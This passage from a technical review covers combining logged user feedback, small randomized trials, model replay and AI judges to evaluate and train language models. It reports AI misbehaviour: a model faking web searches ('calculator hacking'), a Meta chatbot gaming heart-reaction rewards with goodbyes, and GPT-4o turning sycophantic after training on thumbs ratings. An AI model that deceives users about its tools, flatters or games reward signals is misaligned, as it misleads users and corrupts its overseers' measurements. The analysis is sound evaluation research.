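The history also cannot reduce the noise in the new model's approval rate. With 100 users per model, even a perfect history would only halve the squared error of the estimated gap between the models. A developer who trusted the history could assign all 200 users to the new model and halve the squared error again, but could no longer tell whether users had changed.

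### Many estimates at once

One difference between a trial and a log is a poor guide to the log's bias, but differences on many topics together are a better one. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, use them to move all the trial's estimates toward the log's by the same proportion. If every topic is equally important, that proportion is

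λ = Σₖ vₖ / Σₖ (Lₖ − Tₖ)²

where Tₖ and Lₖ are the estimates for topic k and vₖ is the variance of Tₖ. On average, each squared difference equals the trial's variance plus the log's variance plus the squared bias. The ratio therefore estimates the best weight without a separate estimate of the bias. If there are 20 topics with 100 trial labels each, and the differences are typically about 7 points, λ is one half.

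Rosenman and colleagues prove that the expected total squared error is no larger than with the trial alone, however biased the log is. The proof requires that no topic account for more than a quarter of the total variance, weighted by importance, so there must be at least four topics. They also recommend capping λ at 1.

The guarantee covers the total squared error, not the error on each topic. Suppose the log is unbiased on 19 topics but 20 points too high on medical questions. The formula then gives a λ of about 0.56. The squared error falls by 80% on each of the 19 topics and by more than half in total, but it becomes about five times as large on medical questions. A developer who cares most about medical questions can weight them more heavily in the formula or leave them out of the shrinkage. Rosenman and colleagues also offer a version that relies more on the log where the trial is noisier,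 but it would not help here because every topic has the same number of labels.

They also suggest a check on the result. The developer calculates how strong the hidden confounding in the log would have to be to justify the chosen λ. They measure confounding with Γ, a limit on how far a user's true odds of getting the treatment can differ from the odds estimated from the recorded data. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. If λ implies a Γ of 1.01, the method relies on the log more than most analysts would, and the developer might prefer to use the trial alone.

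A developer who has not yet run the trial can use the log to plan it. *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation* (2022) describes how to design an experiment to complement an existing observational study, and reports significant gains in precision after shrinkage.

### Choosing the weight by cross-validation

*Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) chooses the weight λ by testing how well each candidate predicts the trial's results. The method splits the trial into several parts, usually five. For each candidate λ, it combines the log with all but one part and compares the result with the estimate from the part left out. It repeats this for every part, selects the λ with the smallest average squared difference, and applies it to all the data. This procedure validates against randomized data, whereas Loghmani's headline model relied on validation on logged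 clicks, which was misleading.

However, the standard is very noisy, which limits the gains. If the trial has 100 labels, each held-out part has 20, and its average has a standard error of 11 points. Across a range of simulations, the method reduced the squared error by 10% to 35%, compared with the trial alone, when the log's bias was about 0.8 of the trial's standard error (4 points in the example with 100 labels). It broke even at about 1.2 standard errors (6 points). At about 2 standard errors (10 points), its squared error was 1.2 to 1.8 times that of the trial alone.

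Yang and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trial participants, however biased the log is. A method that simply used the log would not have this guarantee. They also prove that no method with this guarantee can shrink its error at a faster rate than 1/n, even if the log is unbiased. A log of unknown quality can therefore save some of the labels a trial needs, but the fraction saved doesn't approach 100% as the log grows.

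Their main example with real data is a 1970s job-training program that economists have long used to test such methods. In the randomized trial of 185 trainees and 260 controls, training raised yearly earnings by $1,794 (standard error $658). If we instead compare the trainees with people from a national survey, training appears to lower earnings by $15,205, because those people were much better off to begin with. Cross-validation almost always gave this comparison a weight of zero.

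The result is less reassuring after adjustment for age, education, past earnings and other variables. The survey then gave an estimate of $4 and the trial gave $1,671. Cross-validation chose an average λ of 0.8, and the combined estimate was $1,282. In this version λ weights the two loss functions, not the estimates themselves, so 0.8 moved the estimate only about a quarter of the way to the survey's. Yang and colleagues tested whether such moves help by simulating data that resembled the real data but had a known effect. The combined estimate was less accurate than the trial alone in five of the six combinations of survey and adjustment that they highlight. A large bias is easy to detect, but adjustment can leave a bias that is too small for a small trial to detect and still large enough to make the combined estimate less accurate.

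### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

Developers can also replace most human labels with labels from an AI judge. Such judges tend to prefer longer answers, answers shown first and answers from models like themselves. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels.

Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 200 other pairs, the judge also prefers the longer answer 70% of the time, but humans prefer it only 55% of the time. The judge is therefore 15 points too high, and subtracting this from its 70% on the large sample gives a corrected figure of 55%. If the judge and the humans disagree on only 15% of the 200 pairs, the corrected figure has a standard error of 2.6 points. The 200 human labels alone would have a standard error of 3.5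 points, and it would take about 375 human labels to reduce that to 2.6.

Debiased DPO (DDPO) applies this subtraction to the training loss. Let ℓ(Z) be the DPO loss on a pair with the human label Z, and ℓ(Ẑ) the loss with the judge's label Ẑ. The method minimizes

(average of ℓ(Ẑ) over the AI-labeled pairs) − (average of w[ℓ(Ẑ) − ℓ(Z)] over the human-labeled pairs)

The weight w corrects for human-labeled responses that come from a different model. Like the weights in off-policy evaluation, it becomes unstable on long texts. If both sets come from the same model, w is 1.

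Xia and colleagues prove a bound on the value lost by DDPO. In this bound, the error from n human labels is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the judge and humans disagree. If the judge and humans disagree on 10% of pairs, 1,000 human labels contribute as little error as 10,000 would without a judge, ignoring constant factors.

Debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO) estimates how often the current policy's responses beat the reference model's, without using the Bradley-Terry model. A judge makes this estimate on newly generated responses, and the method subtracts the judge's error, measured on the human-labeled pairs. The correction requires importance weights for the current policy, which Xia and colleagues clip.

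In most of their tests, they made the "AI" labels by randomly reversing 40% of the original labels, then restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. In the other tests, one language model served as the judge and another stood in for the human. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the dataset's reference answers at the lowest sampling temperature.

| Method and task | Source of errors | Uncorrected | Corrected | All labels correct |
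|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, summaries | Random reversals | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| DDPO, dialogue | Random reversals | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| DDPO, dialogue | Weaker model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| DIPO, summaries | Random reversals | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| DIPO, dialogue | Random reversals | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |
| DIPO, summaries | Weaker model as judge | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

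The corrections help in every row, and DDPO performs almost as well as training on entirely correct labels. But random reversals are a mild bias. If 90% of humans prefer an answer, reversing 40% of the labels at random lowers its share to 58%, which is still a majority. A judge that favors longer answers can make the worse answer win, so the tests with a weaker model as judge are more informative.

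The tests also don't compare DIPO with DPO trained only on the 20% of correct labels, which matters because a judge that is wrong 40% of the time may add more noise than information. When humans are evenly split on a pair, the human label has a variance of 0.25, but the difference between the judge's label and the human one has a variance of 0.40. A variant called DIPO+, which gives the human labels extra weight, scored 77.6% on summaries with random reversals, compared with 71.7% for DIPO. This suggests that the standard correction gives the human labels too little weight.

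A log's bias is harder to correct than a judge's because nobody can rerun the log. A developer can show the judge the same pairs that humans labeled and see each disagreement. If the judge and the humans usually agree, most of the noise cancels. With a log, the developer can't learn how the trial's participants would have voted if they had chosen the model themselves, or whether they would have voted at all. The developer can only compare the average for the people in the log with the average for the people in the trial, and that comparison contains all of the trial's noise. So 200 human labels can correct a good judge and give a better estimate than the labels alone would, but a developer with a log has to trade bias against noise.

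However, the developer can use a reward model trained on the log as a judge of the trial's responses. The randomized data then correct its predictions, as in DR-CPO. The gain depends on how well the reward model predicts individual votes. If it explains 10% of their variance, 100 trial labels give about as much precision as 111 would without the reward model.

DDPO and DIPO treat the human labels as the truth, so, as with CleanRM, the labels should come from a random sample of users rather than from volunteers or paid annotators.

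## Comparing models with a log, a small trial and replay

A developer can rerun models on the prompts in a log, but can't rerun the users' reactions. Jin and Syrgkanis combine such reruns, called replay, with a large log and a small trial. In their setting, users chose among several models and scored the responses. The developer wants to know how good each model would be if everyone used it, and which model to recommend for each prompt.

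### What the developer learns from replay and from the trial

Their causal graph has five variables: the context x (the prompt and whatever else the log records), the user's hidden state u (such as expertise or taste), the chosen model k, the output m and the score Y. In the log, the context and the hidden state both influence which model a user picks. The model and the context determine the output, and the context, the output and the hidden state determine the score. The hidden state is a confounder because it affects both the choice of model and the score.

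A developer who runs a model on stored prompts learns what it would write but not whether users would like it. The trial measures whether users like the responses, and because it assigns models at random, its scores reflect the opinions of a cross-section of users.

Suppose all users ask the same question and get either a detailed or a brief answer. Half are experts, who approve of 80% of detailed answers and 70% of brief ones. The other half are beginners, who approve of 50% of detailed answers and 40% of brief ones. Model A writes a detailed answer 80% of the time and model B 20% of the time. In a trial, participants approve of 65% of detailed answers and 55% of brief ones. Replay gives the mix of answers for each model, so A's value is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 55 = 63% and B's is 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 55 = 57%.

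Suppose that in the log, 90% of beginners chose A and 90% of experts chose B. The raw approval rates are then 51% for A and 69% for B. Replay alone makes this gap much smaller but still puts the wrong model ahead. Only 26% of the people who saw a detailed answer in the log are experts, compared with 74% of those who saw a brief one, so detailed answers have an approval rate of 57.8% and brief ones 62.2%. Combining these rates with replay gives 59% for A and 61% for B.

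### The theorem and its proof

Jin and Syrgkanis make five assumptions:

1. In the trial, the assigned model is unrelated to the user's hidden state, given the context.
2. Replay produces the same distribution of outputs as the deployed model would.
3. A user in a given hidden state gives a particular output the same score, on average, whichever model wrote it and however the user came to see it.
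4. Given the context and the model, the hidden state has no influence on the output.
5. The contexts in the trial have the same distribution as those in which the developer will use the model.

Let r*(x, m) be the average score that trial participants with context x give to output m. Let q(x, k) be the average score model k would receive if everyone with context x used it. The theorem states that

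q(x, k) = Σ_m p_replay(m | x, k) r*(x, m)

for all outputs that also had a chance of appearing in the trial. The proof has four steps.

First, consider the trial participants with context x who saw output m. Their hidden states did not affect which model they got (assumption 1) or what that model wrote (assumption 4). They are therefore the same mix of people as everyone with context x, and

r*(x, m) = Σ_u P(u | x) E[Y | x, m, u]

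Second, imagine that everyone with context x uses model k, and split the average score by output:

q(x, k) = Σ_m P(m | x, do(k)) E[Y | x, m, do(k)]

Third, the people who see output m in this imagined situation are again a fair mix, by assumption 4. Each kind of user scores the output as in the trial, by assumption 3, so the last factor is r*(x, m).

Fourth, the developer can use assumption 2 to replace P(m | x, do(k)) with the frequencies from replay, which gives the theorem. By assumption 5, averaging q(x, k) over the trial's contexts then gives the model's overall value. If the contexts differ, the developer has to reweight them with the transport formula.

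With log data, the argument fails at the first step because the people who saw a given output are not a representative sample. In the example, 26% of those who saw a detailed answer were experts, rather than 50%.

Nothing on the right-hand side of the theorem comes from the log, so the log can make the estimate less noisy but can't make an invalid comparison valid.

If the trial serves every model, the developer doesn't need replay either, since the average score of each model's participants is unbiased. But replay gives a more precise estimate from the same participants. With 100 users per model, the difference between the approval rates of A and B has a standard error of 6.9 points. With replay, the developer pools all 100 people who saw a detailed answer and all 100 who saw a brief one, whichever model wrote it. The estimated gap between the models is then 0.6 times the gap between the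 two kinds of answer, with a standard error of 4.1 points. Plain averages would need 2.8 times as many participants to reach the same precision.

Replay can also compare models that were not in the trial. If a new model C writes detailed answers 60% of the time, its value is 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 55 = 61%, with no new labels needed.

### Six ways to use the log

With real text hardly any output occurs twice, so the developer has to fit r* as a reward model. This is where the log may help. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six families of methods, most of them built on regression with a penalty on large weights:

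- *Trial only* ignores the log.
- *Log only* ignores the trial.
- *Log-based features* uses the log to learn a compact description of the outputs, then fits the scores on that description with trial labels alone.
- *Grounding* fits the scores on the log and uses the trial to estimate a correction, following Kallus and colleagues.
- *CVCI*, the cross-validated causal inference of Yang and colleagues, fits both datasets together with a weight chosen on the trial.
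- *CVCI on residuals* first fits the log, then applies CVCI to the errors that remain.

A simple case shows how biased a log can be and still help. Suppose the score depends on one feature, such as length, with a true weight β. Trial-only regression with a penalty pulls its estimate toward zero, while grounding, in this case, pulls it toward the log's weight. According to a result that Jin and Syrgkanis prove for linear models, grounding has the smaller expected error if the log's weight is closer to β than zero is, assuming the same penalty for both. The log may therefore exaggerate an effect up to twofold and still be useful, but it does harm if it reverses the sign. The log in the example reverses it, making detailed answers appear 4 points worse than brief ones when they are really 10 points better.

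### The summarization benchmark

The main benchmark uses 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarization systems. Sixteen are prompted versions of two Gemma 3 models, and four copy sentences from the article. An AI judge rated one stored summary from each system for each article on faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Four types of simulated users weight these qualities differently, and the target score is the average over the types.

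Jin and Syrgkanis then drew artificial logs and trials from this pool. They assigned systems at random in the trials, but let the user's type influence the choice in the logs. The strength of this influence, β, ranged from 0 to 0.99. They varied the size of the log (2,000 or 20,000 records), the size of the trial (20 or 200 labels) and the scoring formula, for a total of 48 settings with 30 runs each.

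They measured regret, the average score lost by following a method's recommendation for each article instead of picking the best system. The method with the lowest regret may not be the one that picks the best system most often. A method that picks the best system nine times out of ten but loses 0.2 on the tenth has a regret of 0.02, while one that always picks a system 0.01 below the best has a regret of only 0.01. In a related comparison with 24 settings, grounding did best on the ranking measures in every setting but had the lowest regret in only six.

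The table shows the overall results and the regret with 2,000 log records under the simpler scoring formula. Extra regret is the average percentage by which a method's regret exceeded that of the best method in the same setting.

| Method | Average rank | Extra regret | Regret, 20 trial labels | Regret, 200 trial labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | 2.04 | 4.8% | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Log only | 2.83 | 7.9% | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
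| Trial only | 2.90 | 8.8% | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |
| Grounding | 3.21 | 7.9% | 0.0200 | 0.0133 |
| CVCI on residuals | 4.40 | 24.0% | – | – |
| Log-based features | 5.62 | 77.6% | 0.0330 | 0.0184 |

CVCI has the best average rank. It beats the trial-only method with 20 trial labels but does slightly worse with 200. This is expected if a log helps mainly when randomized labels are scarce.

The differences are small, however. Scores run from 0 to 1, so CVCI's lead with 20 labels is less than half a percentage point. Much of that lead could be due to chance. The trial-only method never uses the log, yet its regret with 20 labels was 0.0170 when the log had 2,000 records and 0.0140 when it had 20,000. That difference of 0.0030 can only come from random variation between runs.

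CVCI's success also has little to do with correcting the log. Its regret was the same with 20 labels as with 200, and with 2,000 log records it was the same as the log-only method's. Cross-validation seems to have put nearly all the weight on the log. One reason may be that Jin and Syrgkanis adapted the method to leave out whole systems and test how well each weight predicts those systems' average scores. With 20 labels spread over 20 systems, each average is based on one or two labels.

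A log-only method can do this well only if the confounding is mild, as it is in this design. Each type of user scores a summary by a weighted average of the same four ratings, so a summary that is equally good on all four gets the same score from everyone. No type is generally harsher than the others, whereas the beginners are in the example with models A and B.

The other scoring formula magnifies differences among the best summaries and penalizes unsupported claims. Under this formula, average regret was 0.0423 for CVCI and 0.0376 for the trial-only method. CVCI has the best average rank, but it can still lose more value than another method, depending on the definition of a good summary.

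Confounding is easier to see in a separate simulation, where Jin and Syrgkanis generated the scores and so knew the true values. With 100 trial labels and strong confounding (β of 0.8 or more), the log-only method had the lowest regret of all when the log had 2,000 records, but the trial-only method won when the log had 20,000. The trial-only results are the same in both cases, so the log-only method's regret must have risen by at least 0.002 with ten times as much data. The likely reason is its fixed penalty on large weights, which shrinks the confounded weights along with the rest when the log is small, as it did for Loghmani's headlines. The penalty has less influence as the log grows, so the regression fits the confounding more closely.

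### The coding benchmark

In the other benchmark, the outputs are patches that AI agents wrote for software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real coding problems. Jin and Syrgkanis scored each patch on whether it fixed the issue, as determined by tests, and on its size, locality and focus on the issue. They weighted a successful fix by a number α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the score depends only on the other three measures, and at α = 1 a successful fix counts fully. Every comparison used 2,000 log records and 100 trial labels.

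The method with log-based features had 0.0039 lower regret than the better of CVCI and the log-only method at α = 0, about the same regret at α = 0.25, and 0.0415 higher regret at α = 1. Its compact description comes from statistics about the patches. These statistics explain 35% of the variance in the score at α = 0 but only 8% at α = 1. Whether the patch works explains almost none of the variance at α = 0 and 97% at α = 1.

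How a developer compresses logged outputs before the trial therefore determines what the trial can detect. If the compressed description captures tidiness but not correctness, trial labels about correctness are of little use. The benchmark is less informative about the other methods, because the gap between the best two methods was below 0.0015 in 20 of its 25 settings.

### When the doubly robust step hurts

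Jin and Syrgkanis also tested whether a doubly robust step improves estimates of each system's overall value. The step uses data from the trial participants who got a system to correct the average prediction for that system's replayed outputs. The table gives the root mean square error before and after this step on the summarization benchmark with 20,000 log records.

| Method | 100 trial labels | 200 trial labels | 800 trial labels |
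|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0479 → 0.0459 | 0.0479 → 0.0410 | 0.0479 → 0.0310 |
| CVCI | 0.0479 → 0.0724 | 0.0479 → 0.0572 | 0.0479 → 0.0325 |
| Log-based features | 0.0226 → 0.0749 | 0.0187 → 0.0634 | 0.0190 → 0.0298 |
| Trial only | 0.1092 → 0.2495 | 0.0809 → 0.1528 | 0.0604 → 0.0798 |

At every trial size, the step helps the log-only method and makes two of the others worse. It helps CVCI only with 800 labels. With 100 labels and 20 systems, the correction for each system is estimated from about five people, so it adds a lot of noise. That is worthwhile only if the reward model has a large bias to remove. In a simulation with strong self-selection and a deliberately poor reward model, the step reduced the error from 0.0738 to 0.0347 with 400 labels, and from 0.0663 to 0.0154 with 3,200.

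Log-based features gave the most accurate overall values for the systems but the worst recommendations for individual articles. A developer who wants to launch one model for everybody might therefore choose a different method from one who wants to route each prompt to the best model.

### What the benchmarks leave untested

The five assumptions hold by construction in all these tests. The logs and trials come from the same pool, with the same users and the same scoring rule, and looking up the stored output takes the place of replay. On the summarization benchmark, a log of 20,000 records repeats about 760 distinct summaries, so it contains nearly everything a system could write for those articles. The results show which methods use scarce labels efficiently when the theorem applies, but not whether it applies to a real product. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision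 with a live randomized trial.

The theorem also does not correct for trial participants who leave no score.

### Replays that differ from the deployed model

OpenAI has compared replay's predictions with models' behavior after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. They cut off each sampled conversation after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader then estimated how often the model misbehaved in each of 20 ways, such as producing hateful content or deceiving the user about its tools. After the release, the same grader measured the actual rates.

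Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and were generally within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Replay did not significantly outperform assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it usually did better where a rate changed by half or more.

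Williams and colleagues then separated two sources of error, which correspond to assumptions 2 and 5. They tested the replay by rerunning GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and comparing the results with its actual behavior there. They tested the change in prompts by comparing these reruns with reruns of GPT-5.4 on its predecessor's conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

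These were rare events, and an average approval rate would hardly change because of something that happens 35 times in 100,000 replies. But a replay can also go wrong in common ways, for example when the deployed model's tools are missing. If model A wrote detailed answers 80% of the time in deployment but only 50% in replay, its estimated value would be 60% instead of 63%. Jin and Syrgkanis's doubly robust step would not remove this error, because it corrects the predictions for the outputs participants saw, not the replayed ones. A version that subtracted the average prediction for the replayed outputs from each participant's score would remove the error, but the estimate would be noisier.

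Tool calls are hard to replay because their results depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools in internal coding sessions. When the imitator had no extra information, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

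Conversations with several turns raise another problem, because a user's second message depends on the first answer. If the old model's vague answers led many users to ask what it meant, replaying a new model on those follow-up questions measures how well it clears up confusion it might never have caused. Treating the whole conversation as the output violates assumption 4, because the output then depends on what the user types, and therefore on the hidden state. Jin and Syrgkanis leave such conversations to future work. In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but they were predicting misbehavior in a single reply, not satisfaction with a conversation.

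### Models that remember their users

Assumption 4 also fails if the model has a memory that the log omits. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts to the underlying models through a programming interface, which has no memory of users. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the answers without memory but in only 35% of those in users' accounts. Other differences between the app and the programming interface, such as hidden instructions, may account for part of this gap. In that case, replay without the app's settings violates assumption 2 instead, and the developer still gets the wrong outputs.

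To see how memory affects the theorem, suppose model A now gives detailed answers to all experts and 60% of beginners, while model B gives them to 40% of experts and no beginners. Overall, A and B still give detailed answers 80% and 20% of the time, and their true values are still 63% and 57%. But 70% of the trial participants who see a detailed answer are now experts, so the approval rates are 71% for detailed answers and 49% for brief ones. Combining these rates with replay gives estimates of 67% for A and 53% for B, so the estimated gap is more than twice the true gap.

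The plain averages from the trial are still correct, because the trial still assigned models at random. A developer can test assumption 4 by comparing these averages with the estimates from replay. The doubly robust step makes the same comparison and would bring the estimates back to 63% and 57%, which is a reason to use it even where it adds noise. A model that was not in the trial has no scores to compare.

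The direct remedy is to record the memory as part of the context in both the trial and replay, and to give it to the reward model too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected about 1,000 judgments from 87 people, each comparing an answer that drew on the user's stored memories with one that did not. People did not consistently prefer the answers with memory, and sometimes they strongly preferred the ones without. Existing automatic evaluators did not reliably predict these choices. A score therefore depends on the information the model has about the user as well as on the text, and a small trial will contain few examples of any particular kind of memory.

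### Users who know which model they chose

Assumption 3 rules out any effect of a model's name or reputation on its scores. An experiment in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) raises doubts about this. Participants chose between a model labeled with five stars for performance and one with three, without knowing that both were GPT-4o mini. Of the 173 people who also saw an energy label that favored the three-star model, 68 chose it. Their median satisfaction was 5.33, compared with 6.00 for those who chose the five-star model.

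Klesel and Messer interpret this as a placebo effect, but the participants chose their own model, and people who choose the greener option may be harder to please whatever they use. That would be ordinary confounding, which random assignment removes. If the label itself lowered satisfaction, however, the score depends on more than the output, and the theorem fails. Assigning the labels at random would distinguish the two explanations.

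Suppose two models write identical answers, but one has a label that raises its approval rate by 10 percentage points. In a trial with visible labels, their approval rates are 60% and 50%. Replay shows no difference between the outputs, so the combined estimate is 55% for both. A developer choosing which answers to train on would want the combined estimate, which ignores the label, but one predicting ratings after a launch would need the trial rates, which include its effect.

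Choosing a model may also affect how people score it. If people like a model better because they picked it, the same person would give the same answer a higher score in the log than in the trial. The theorem does not use the log, so it would still hold for a product that assigns models to its users, but not for one that lets them choose.

### Outputs that the trial never contained

A new model may also write answers unlike anything in the trial. Suppose model D gives a detailed answer half the time and an interactive table the other half, and no trial participant ever saw a table. Its value is 0.5 × 65% plus half the unknown approval rate for tables, or anywhere from 32.5% to 82.5%. A reward model would predict a single figure, but its estimate for tables would be extrapolated rather than based on randomized scores. To look for this problem, developers can count how many of the trial's outputs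 resemble the new model's, adapting a check that Landesberg and Narayan recommend for logs.

If the log contained tables but the trial did not, the log would do more than reduce noise, because it would be the only source of information about them. But the developer would have to assume something about the log's bias on tables, as in experimental grounding. In the example with models A and B, approval in the log is 7 points too low for detailed answers and 7 points too high for brief ones, so these errors don't show whether approval for tables is too high or too low.

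## Deployed systems trained on user reactions and tested by randomized trial

Companies with live products usually use logged feedback and randomized trials separately. They train a model on logged reactions, then run an A/B test to decide whether to release it. Three of the companies' own accounts describe this practice. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used click records to train a model that writes advertisements for Meta's customers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on users' heart-emoji reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

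| | Meta's ad texts | Meta's chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | Clicks on about 7 million pairs of texts | Hearts, or their absence, on 1 million responses | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down |
| Randomized | Which of two models 34,849 advertisers got | Which of three models users got | Which version a small number of users got |
| Length of trial | 10 weeks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Measured in the trial | Click rate | Heart rate | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage |

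In all three cases the company used the trial only to check the finished model. None of the trials corrected the reward.

### Ad texts and clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations of their ad text. The advertiser picks up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favors those that perform best. The logged click data came from an older feature, in which advertisers wrote all the versions themselves. Jiang and colleagues paired versions of the same ad that differed only in the body text and counted the one with the higher click rate as preferred. Pairing keeps the product's appeal from affecting the comparison, as it did for the article's appeal in the Upworthy data. A reward model trained on the click rates of individual texts instead of pairs was worse at ranking similar texts.

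The pairs are less clean than Upworthy's. Meta's older feature "tests and optimizes" the versions, so it may not have shown them to random users. If it sent one version to people who click more, the reward model was trained to score that text higher because of who saw it. The labels are also noisy, because a version needed only 2,000 views. At 2,000 views each, a text with a true click rate of 3.0% will beat one with a true rate of 3.3% about 29% of the time. This may partly explain why the reward model picked the winner in only 57% of held-out pairs. If 29% of the labels were wrong, a model that picked the better text two times in three would also score 57%.

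Reinforcement learning reliably raised the reward model's scores, but after too many steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on other data, and a small round of human labeling to help choose an earlier version.

The A/B test ran from February 16 to April 25, 2024. About half of the advertisers got the new model, AdLlama, and the rest got a model trained only to imitate good examples. AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 13%. The test randomized advertisers, not the people who saw the ads, so it measures the effect of offering an advertiser the tool. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, which gives the delivery system more to choose from, so part of the gain may come from the number of texts rather than their quality.

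Jiang and colleagues call the click rate a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to measure well. If one click in ten leads to a purchase, measuring the same relative gain in purchases takes about ten times as many views. They describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which assumes that the extra clickers buy about as often as the others. If the share of clickers who buy fell from 10% to 9.4%, 6.7% more clicks would bring no extra sales, and neither the log nor the trial would show the drop.

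### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a response with a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. About 0.1% of responses get one. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million responses, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict this reaction. They treated every response without a heart as a negative example, even if the user liked it. The classifier had an AUC of 0.85 on later conversations.

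Some of that accuracy may come from recognizing the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the response. Hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one as they say goodbye. The researchers tested whether a reward model can learn from single labeled responses instead of pairs by keeping one randomly chosen response from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Accuracy at ranking pairs fell by only about 3%. However, the prompt strongly predicts the label in Meta's log, while in this test it didn't help predict the label because every prompt was equally likely to keep its preferred or its rejected response.

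Ten earlier A/B tests provide better evidence. Across the models in those tests, the classifier's average prediction on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured change in the rate of heart reactions. This check is a good use of old randomized data, although the data were not used to retrain the classifier. The tests also covered only models that had not been optimized for hearts, and a reward model's errors matter most once training starts to exploit them.

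The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight on hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a reward model trained on annotators' judgments.

| Weight on hearts | Heart rate against baseline | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
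|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

At a baseline rate of 0.1%, these gains would raise the number of hearts per million prompts from 1,000 to about 1,097 and 1,280. The significance test treats prompts as independent, but the experiment randomized users, and one user may send many prompts. If this raises the variance by even a fifth, the smaller gain is no longer significant, though the larger one still is.

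The version with the highest weight sometimes answered gibberish with a goodbye, several turns in a row. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the log, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The word itself may have had no effect, like the "Happy Monday!" that Loghmani planted, since people leave hearts at the end of a conversation, where goodbyes also occur. Even if the word did double the chance of a heart, two extra goodbyes per hundred responses would raise the heart rate by only about 2%, so the most visible gaming explains little of the 28% gain. Han and colleagues think training mainly made the tone more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

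Choosing a version by its rate of heart reactions alone would have meant releasing the one that says goodbye most often. The researchers found this problem by reading conversations, and they consider the middle version a better balance. They also found that the classifier was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, another problem that the rate of heart reactions would not reveal.

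### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and users soon complained of sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt that Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

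The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The company's offline test results also generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

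The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss it. Four employees also said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily with the new version. The test had therefore recorded usage as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and both favored the new version.

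Training had pushed the model toward answers that users give a thumbs-up, and the A/B test confirmed that users did so, so a larger test would not have helped.

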